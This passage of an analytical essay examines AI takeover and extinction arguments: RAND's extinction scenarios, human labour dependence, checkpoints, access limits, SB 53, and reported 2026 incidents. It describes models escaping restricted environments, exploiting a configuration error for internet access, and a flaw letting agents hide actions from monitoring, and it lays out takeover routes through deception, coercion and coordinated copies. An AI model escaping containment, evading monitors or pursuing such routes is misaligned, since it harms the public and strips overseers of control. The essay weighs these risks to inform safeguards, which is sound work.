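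The comparison with God won't persuade someone who would find such a God oppressive. The alien example is more persuasive, but it supports the case only for a being that would interfere for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be such a being. Sparrow can also reply that a good use of unchecked power doesn't make the people under it free, and shows only that something else can matter more than their freedom.

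A critic of the takeover argument can accept everything Sparrow says about freedom and still deny that the machine is dangerous. If it never interferes, people lose a political status, but nobody goes hungry or loses a home, and people make their own decisions as before. Bales notes that some people would deny that unused power disempowers anyone. He distinguishes the mere potential to dominate from the active use of that power, and from two further losses, those of people's ability to build good lives and of humanity's influence over where civilisation is going. A superintelligence that left us alone might cause neither loss.

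The critic's reply is right about a machine that is certain never to interfere. For any other machine, unused power is still dangerous, because the machine's goals might change or people might have misjudged them. People who know that a machine could overrule them may also start to flatter it or avoid decisions it might oppose. That would be a real loss, even though the machine had done nothing. But the loss comes from people's beliefs about the machine, and they might behave the same way towards a weak system that they wrongly thought was powerful.

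None of this supports the claim that a machine can threaten people without being able to act. Domination in Pettit's sense requires the ability to interfere, which a superintelligence sealed in a box that nobody will ever open doesn't have. Sparrow's argument applies to a machine that could act but never does, so it relies on the channel requirement. The argument is about who should hold power, and someone could accept it while thinking the chance of a harmful takeover is zero.

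## What a takeover needs beyond the power to harm

Sparrow's superintelligence already has the power to overrule everyone. The AI agents that criminals used in autumn 2026 helped them steal personal data in South Korea, but nobody thinks those agents were close to running the country. The takeover argument needs an account of how AI would get from causing that kind of harm to having the power to overrule everyone, and both sides tend to leave this out. Defenders sometimes treat a theft or a simulated blackmail as a small-scale takeover. Critics sometimes reply that a machine couldn't keep the power stations running by itself, as if that made the theft harmless.

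### Four outcomes

Serious harm here means deaths or large losses among particular people or organisations, like the spoiled food and fires in the French supermarkets. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a country or the whole world, such as a terrible pandemic, that leaves the survivors still running their own affairs. Carlsmith uses "catastrophe" for something worse in his last premise. The third outcome is takeover, and the fourth is extinction, the death of every human being.

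Serious harm, catastrophe, takeover and extinction usually each require more action than the one before. A single break-in can cause serious harm, while a catastrophe requires either many such acts or one whose effects spread. In a takeover, AI systems also have to keep control while people try to get it back. To cause extinction, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments we live in, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce.

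A plague could cause human extinction without an AI takeover. If it killed everyone, including the people who maintain the data centres, no AI system would be running afterwards to control anything.

Evidence about one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the next. A hundred more thefts like the South Korean one would be good evidence that AI agents can steal data, but almost no evidence that they could govern a country. Conversely, a proof that no AI could kill everyone would leave open whether one could kill a billion people. Public discussion often conflates these outcomes. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the question is how AI would kill everyone, but the answer describes two paths to "catastrophe", in which people either weaponise AI or lose control of it.

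### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most detailed attempt to study extinction separately is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer says he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of society didn't count as extinction.

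They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. In the nuclear scenario, an AI somehow launches all the world's 12,000 or more warheads. They still expected some people to survive, because people are too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

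Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 alive, a disease would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people. He believes a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would then have to find and kill them by other means. The team couldn't determine whether extinction this way was likely, and couldn't rule it out.

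The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the team called this "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear what part AI would play. Production on that scale would be hard to hide from the people making the gas and from scientists who measure the air.

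From these scenarios the team drew up four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail to cause extinction. Two of these closely resemble the effector and self-sufficiency requirements, so critics such as Mueller, who thinks a threat to humanity would need effectors on a vast scale, can find support here. But the conclusion applies only to extinction. By the study's standard, a pathogen that killed all but 800,000 people would count as a failure, although it would be by far the worst event in human history.

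The last item on the list, the ability to run without human maintainers, also seems too strong for the climate scenario. In The Sociable's account, the minimum requirements for that scenario are the objective, the ability to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing, and the ability to conceal it. Running without maintainers isn't among them, probably because the gases would continue to heat the planet after the last data centre had lost power. An AI that has to hunt for survivors, as in the disease scenario, needs to outlast its maintainers, but one whose method works unattended may not.

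Studying the methods one at a time may also make extinction look harder than it is. The team acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, for example by following a less lethal pathogen with nuclear strikes on any survivors. They added that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer concludes that it isn't absurd to say AI could kill everyone one day, but that each route would be immensely difficult.

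### Whether control would come first

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects, among other things, that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair objection to reading the study as proof that extinction is impossible, but it is weaker against what Vermeer actually concluded.

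The Observatory's main argument is that people who seize power by force rarely do it by killing everyone. When German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI could likewise gain control by breaking people's ability or will to resist. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

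If this is right, an AI wouldn't need all four of RAND's capabilities at the start. It could take control while it still depended on people, then have them build the robots that would replace them. Isolated communities would also matter much less, because the AI could take a century to find them.

Rotterdam is a poor model for the first step, though. The bombing came at the end of a five-day invasion, when a German army was already in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI system that destroyed a city would have no army behind it unless it had recruited or built one. People also surrender because they expect to live. The Dutch would have had much less reason to stop fighting if they had believed the Germans meant to kill them all, so a system that aimed at extinction would have to hide its aim from the people it wanted to surrender. The occupation ended after five years because other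 countries were still fighting, whereas a takeover in the argument's sense would have to leave nobody able to reverse it.

The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs through the media until they no longer resisted, or steal money and hire whoever it needed. It admits that this is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it. The reply therefore shows that RAND's study isn't evidence against a takeover, but provides little evidence for one.

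### Takeover without extinction

Even people who take the danger of a takeover very seriously don't all expect it to kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an AI safety organisation, gives rough estimates of what would happen to people if misaligned systems had seized effectively all power. The estimated chance of extinction is about 25%. If the species survived, about 35% of people would still die on average, which gives:

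expected share of people killed = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The largest danger in these estimates is that machines would expand their industry without regard for people, perhaps until the oceans boiled. Keeping people alive through this might delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the machines would eventually control, so a system that cared even slightly about human survival might do it. The chance that a system would care at least that much is about 85% in the notes, and the chance that such a system would still fail to protect people is about 20%. The chance that it would both care and protect them is therefore roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

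The exact figures deserve little weight, since the author describes them as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A reader who broadly accepted the reasoning put the chance of the slight motive at 10% to 15% at most, which would make extinction much more likely. Still, the notes make it clear that whether a takeover leads to extinction depends on what the systems want once nobody can stop them, and evidence that they could win doesn't show what that is.

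They also raise the possibility that a less powerful AI might have to kill a great many people to be reasonably sure of taking control, while a very powerful one might do so without killing many. Even a system that isn't capable of a takeover may be able to cause a catastrophe in a failed attempt.

### Whether machines would protect the people they need

The classic reason for doubting that AI would destroy humanity is that it would be destroying its own support. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023). They observed that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment, and concluded that none of these applied to AI.

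Richards and colleagues pointed out that people supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous if machines did all the mining and shipping, built and maintained the power stations, made the chips, constructed the data centres and laid the internet cables. Until then, it would presumably try to preserve people, recognising that it needed them about as much as they need the plants that produce oxygen. Richards and colleagues expected full automation to take a long time, with many points at which people could intervene.

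The need for maintenance is a good reason to doubt that a system that wants to survive and plans for the long term would kill everyone soon, even if it otherwise would. Without those assumptions, the argument is much weaker. A system that could achieve its goal within days has no reason to keep the power stations running for another year. And if a person is using the system as a weapon, its need for maintenance gives that person no reason to hold back.

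An AI system that depends on people doesn't need all of them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Even 80 million would be only 1% of humanity. The true number would be higher, because those workers need farmers, doctors and eventually children to replace them, but needing this larger group would give the system no reason to preserve anyone else.

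The comparison with plants also weakens the reassurance. We depend on plants completely, yet we decide which ones grow where and cut down forests when it suits us. Plants have survived as a group without any say in the future. If an AI depended on people in the same way, that would make human extinction less likely, but the AI could still take over.

### Whether people would keep working

Richards and colleagues consider the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into doing the work it needs. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies now train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That may help against deception, but it won't help people who know whom they are working for and are afraid to stop.

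Cotra describes a society in which AI systems have the knowledge, and unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out the systems' instructions. Her opponent in the debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, agrees that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people affordably. He doesn't think people would put up with it, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

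There is some historical support for both views. The Dutch railways kept running for most of the German occupation, but their workers went on strike in September 1944. Forced labour can last for years, but it is unreliable, and somebody has to guard the workers. An AI system without a robot army would need human guards, who could also refuse.

The number of workers therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that one guard can control 20 workers. A system that depended on 40 million workers would need 2 million guards, about the size of a very large army. If it depended on 1,000 workers, it would need 50. Cotra and Lee disagree about how few workers a system could depend on if it still needed some. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough, with millions of robots doing most of the physical work. Lee expects the figure to be far higher because the remaining tasks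 would be spread across the world. For example, if a machine in a Chilean mine jammed and needed a person to free the part, someone in Chile would have to do it.

Cotra thinks that once the number of people needed is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important for takeover scenarios. This seems right, so the protection people get from being needed would become weak well before it disappeared.

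### How soon industry could run without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone to forecast, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

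Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about robots. Lee says today's humanoid robots are far worse than people at handling objects, and that they wear out. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has failed is, he argues, a poor substitute for a worker. He also recalls visiting Starship, a company whose small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but that still hasn't happened. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor control than by poor bodies, so better AI would make existing machines much more useful.

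They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of the missing workers knew which settings kept a particular machine running. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this kind of knowledge, and that more capable systems might work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks that very advanced AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example.

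In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast automated industry could grow. He assumes an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates that physical output could double about once a year if machines did all the work and most output went into building more machines.

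Part of the reason is that robot labour would be cheap. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It saves $720 a day, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Growth would be slower at first because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and about two more to double again. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

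Binder's calculation doesn't settle the dispute between Cotra and Lee, because it assumes that the kind of AI whose arrival they are trying to predict already exists. Binder says nobody knows whether it will come in 2030 or 2050. He partly answers Lee's point about hands by noting that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook, so a robot may not need anything as good as a human hand.

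He also argues that a few tasks that machines couldn't do would hardly slow the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But the remaining tasks may be a serious obstacle to takeover, because even an economy 20 times the size of today's would stop if the people doing them all walked out. Lee expects something like this arrangement to last, with machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and people doing the rest.

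Even when machines could replace people, AI would still depend on human labour until somebody installed those machines. Cotra gives the example of power stations that people continue to build and maintain even though AI could do the work. She doubts that this delay would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, since each company would gain by automating first. For most of the economy it could easily last longer. Dependence on human labour therefore protects people today, but nobody knows when that protection will end, and the forecasts range from the early 2030s to never.

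### Intelligence, authority and many copies

An AI system that still needed people would have to get many of them to obey it in order to take control. Defenders of the takeover argument often expect great intelligence to make this possible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the reasoning before criticising the wider argument. On this reasoning, AI systems would come to control the future because their far greater intelligence would give them better access to power and resources than people have.

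The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, disputes the link between intelligence and power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, we would expect physicists to run the world, and they don't. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Developers are training AI systems to be good at valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that this kind of skill brings much power.

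Patel is right that a high score on a mathematics test doesn't imply political power. But he also allows that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability already includes persuasion and political strategy, so Patel's argument is weaker against that definition than against the idea that a scientific genius could rule the world from a laptop.

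Patel's own historical example suggests a reply. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. One of Patel's readers answered that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. A commenter on the forum copy of his post imagined thousands of nearly identical copies cooperating on the same goals in ways people might be unable to prevent or even detect. Holden Karnofsky had argued earlier, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI systems no more intelligent than people could come to outnumber people and have more resources, giving the systems an advantage if they coordinated.

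Thousands of copies of an AI system working together resemble the staff of an institution more than a lone genius. They might cooperate better than human staff, who have their own careers and families to consider. That isn't guaranteed, since some agents at the simulated mathematics conference cheated and others organised a boycott against them. Copies would also share the same weaknesses, and people who caught one copy stealing would have good reason to suspect the rest.

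The reply is weaker on authority, which is Patel's main point. An institution has authority because outsiders recognise that authority. A bank can move its customers' money because the customers, the courts and other banks accept that it may. Ten thousand copies of an AI system in a data centre have no more legal authority than one copy. To get authority, they would have to work inside a company or government that already had it, or deceive people into thinking their orders came from someone with the right to give them.

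Patel expects AI to gain influence through automated firms that outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. That is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a coup. A firm run by AI would have customers, contracts and a bank account, and most of the people working for it would see no reason to stop. It could gain a great deal of power, but probably over years, and a government could still regulate it or close it down during that time.

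### How much of the self-sufficiency requirement stands

Under the self-sufficiency requirement, an AI system is a threat only if it can do without human labour. This is false for serious harm, which a system could do before it needed any human labour. In autumn 2026, attackers using AI agents broke into some systems within hours, and a data centre could easily keep running for that long after all its staff had gone home.

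An AI system would not need to be independent of people to cause most catastrophes. A disease continues to spread after the system that arranged its release has shut down, and so does a failure in a network that many companies share. Dependence on people would matter more in a long campaign, such as a war, because people would have months to cut off the system's power and supplies.

A takeover has to last, so the system would need labour for as long as it stayed in control, but humans could supply that labour. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while people still did key physical tasks for them. The action requirement, as it stands, therefore fails for takeover too. Critics would do better to defend the weaker condition that a system which needs human workers must be able to prevent them from collectively stopping work. This condition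 is very hard to meet while the system needs tens of millions of people in many countries, and no experiment or incident so far comes close to showing that an AI system could meet it. It would be much easier to meet if the system needed only a few thousand people.

The requirement is strongest for extinction. A system would have to be able to run without human help if it aimed to outlast humanity or had to track down isolated survivors. The exception is a system whose goals don't depend on its own survival and which has found a method, such as the industrial gases, that would kill the remaining people even after its servers had failed.

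## Withholding the means of action as a safeguard

An AI system that tried to overheat the planet with industrial gases would need a chemical industry. People would have to give it control of one, or fail to notice that it had taken control. If danger depends on action, people can reduce it by deciding what a system may control, even when they can't tell what it would do with more freedom. Critics of the takeover argument find this reassuring because they expect people to keep that control for themselves. Defenders doubt that people will keep it, or that keeping it would help for long against a very capable system.

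### The checkpoints argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three objections, found mostly in newspapers and online essays, as premises and conclusions. One of them, the checkpoints argument, is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence before it can destroy them. The shortest version comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from malicious use.

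Slightly shortened, the argument is:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include decisions about whether to
   - build a superintelligent AI at all;
   - give up control of the resources it needs to exist and function;
   - develop a fully automated economy;
   - give it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare;
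   - shut it down if it begins to pose a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity by making the right decisions.

The argument allows for the possibility that a superintelligence may be built and may have goals that conflict with ours, but its conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the worst. Anyone who offers it as a reason not to worry needs the further premise that people will use at least one of their chances to do so.

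Five chances may seem to make that very likely. If people had an even chance of stopping the danger at each checkpoint, and the chances were independent, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time. But people who don't realise that a system is dangerous will pass every checkpoint for the same reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that nobody recognises the danger in time, and that otherwise each checkpoint has an even chance of working. Then:

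P(all five missed) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.32

Five more checkpoints would only reduce this to about 0.30. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that additional approval steps may fail together if they rely on the same data or the same mistaken assumption.

### Before and after a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues think most of the checkpoints come too late. Once a superintelligence exists, they argue, people could no longer count on controlling its resources, stopping it from automating the economy, keeping it away from weapons or shutting it down. They use Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which include planning and persuasion. Such a system could make money on the financial markets, impersonate people to win support, and hack into a weapons facility. It could also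 copy itself and make essential services depend on it, so an off switch would be of little use.

They find the decision about whether to build a superintelligence more promising, but it depends on people recognising when they are about to build something dangerous and cooperating to prevent it. Recognition is difficult because AI models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and because research into a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Cooperation is difficult because companies that compete for profit have a reason to play down the risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit where Uuk works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading AI company joined.

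Developments in 2026 were a little more encouraging. Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn, and that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. In the same week, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An 11-day pause by one company falls far short of the agreement among rivals that Swoboda and colleagues think necessary.

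### How much the reply assumes

The argument against the later checkpoints relies heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If a system is far better than people at virtually everything, it will also be better at outwitting whoever guards the switch. But the definition covers cognitive ability, not access. A superintelligence would need a brokerage account before it could trade. It might steal one, but only if it already had a channel for doing so. However intelligent a system is, the argument therefore applies only if the system already has some way to affect the outside world.

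The later checkpoints are much more useful against a less capable system. Such a system might be better than most people at hacking and writing, but often make mistakes in long plans and be unable to reliably hide its activities. If its operators refuse it a login, it may never get one. It can copy itself only to computers it has reached, and may leave traces that lead security staff to the copies. Ordinary precautions still seem to work against systems of this kind, judging by the NCSC's assessment of the attacks in autumn 2026.

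This should only partly reassure a critic, because people are already giving less capable systems ways to act. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since specialised abilities, wide deployment and influence over important decisions can create serious risks. They add that this doesn't show that a moderately capable system could cause an existential catastrophe.

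If they are right, people are already making some of the decisions on the checkpoint list, but in small steps. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox, and a month later her manager might let it approve refunds. Each permission may be sensible on its own, but a society could give up control of important resources through millions of them without anyone ever asking whether it should.

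### Limits on access and authority

The case for these limits doesn't depend on predicting a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Basis Point Insight's summary of their essay, they consider power more important than intelligence when assessing risk. They also expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI, for example by monitoring and auditing it. If they are right, developers can keep making systems more intelligent as long as the people who use them limit the systems' power.

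Sienicki and Sienicki explain how an AI system's power can differ from its intelligence by distinguishing intelligence from resources, authority and coordination. Resources include money, computing power, tools and help from people. Authority is the right to make decisions on someone's behalf, so a system allowed only to recommend a payment has less authority than one allowed to send the money. Coordination matters because several systems working together may have more influence than any of them alone. An operator can change all three without altering the model.

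This is a great practical advantage, because nobody yet knows how to check reliably whether a model has a hidden goal. An engineer who is unsure can still give it read-only access to a database, so that it can look up records but not change them. Limits can even put a figure on the worst case. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices, its bank refuses to transfer more than €5,000 a day on the agent's instructions, and the staff check the accounts every ten days. Then:

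maximum loss before a check = €5,000 × 10 = €50,000

The figure is the same however intelligent the agent is, and whether it is honest, mistaken or scheming. But it holds only if the bank enforces the limit and the agent has no other way to move money. The agent might persuade an employee with a higher limit to make a transfer, or discover that its login allows more than its written instructions do. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that limits should also cover indirect channels, including people and other software that act on a system's output.

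Requiring a person to approve every action is a common safeguard, but it easily becomes a formality. A clerk who spent five minutes on each of 200 payments a day would need almost 17 hours, so in practice she would approve most of them without looking. Sienicki and Sienicki say that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and must be able to refuse in practice. They recommend stronger authorisation for actions that could have greater consequences. The clerk's company could let the agent make small payments to known suppliers without approval and send her only the ten most unusual ones, which would take her 50 minutes. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that delay can do harm. An agent that detects a gas leak, for example, should be able to close the valve without waiting for approval.

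Limits also tend to loosen over time. Operators may give a system more to do because it has worked well, because the restrictions are inconvenient, or because they face economic pressure to turn tools into agents. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the restrictions in place when a system is first deployed are incomplete evidence of later restrictions. This weakens the reassurance offered by Narayanan and Kapoor, who present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription may be excellent advice, but it makes people safer only if companies follow it.

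### Output and conduct in law

Legislators have had to decide what an AI system must be able to do before the law applies to it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses nearly the same wording (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

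Neither definition requires a body or control of machinery. Both count a recommendation as an output, even though it changes nothing until somebody follows it, so they are much closer to the channel requirement than to the effector requirement. However, they define AI rather than dangerous AI, and an email spam filter could meet them.

SB 53 deals with danger separately, in its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

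- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or certain criminal conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An AI system can give expert assistance just by answering someone who can use the answer, but it can't carry out an unsupervised cyberattack unless it can act on its own. It makes sense to list the two separately because they call for different safeguards. Taking away a model's tools and logins may stop it from attacking a network, but won't stop it from telling someone in a chat window how to make a weapon. A developer can reduce that risk by training the model to refuse or by restricting who may use it.

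The definition also covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a stored model can count before anyone has used it, perhaps because thieves could copy it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a related duty for large developers, who must report to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the catastrophic risk from their own internal use of such models.

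SB 53 is less helpful for deciding what a particular system should be allowed to access. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Such a model meets the threshold whether it runs in an isolated laboratory or has access to a bank's accounts, although it could do far more damage with that access. A model trained with less computation than that would not meet the threshold, even with the same access.

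### OpenAI's pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined the affected projects one by one. It said that meeting its higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

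Another restriction failed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to test its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

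The September incident is good evidence that people can notice a lapse, stop a system and revoke its access, as Schmidt expected. But it was a fairly easy case, because the model was still in research, so no hospital or bank depended on it, and the company that detected the problem also had the authority to stop the training. The pause would have been much harder if the model had already been running essential services for thousands of customers.

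The year's incidents also show that such limits can easily fail through ordinary mistakes. Axios reported that Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access they were not supposed to have during testing, so those models had no restriction to bypass. Companies also cannot assume that they will notice every lapse. Earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

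OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company restricts what models can access during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. A model gets broader access when employees start using it and again when it goes on sale, and the company then relies more on the model's alignment and on other controls. The strictest limits therefore apply before most people can use the model. A model that had no internet access during training may later run an agent that a customer connects to an email account and a credit card. Withholding access gives developers time to study the model's behavior, but it protects customers later only if the developers find the problems and are willing to delay the release. Arab News reported that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.
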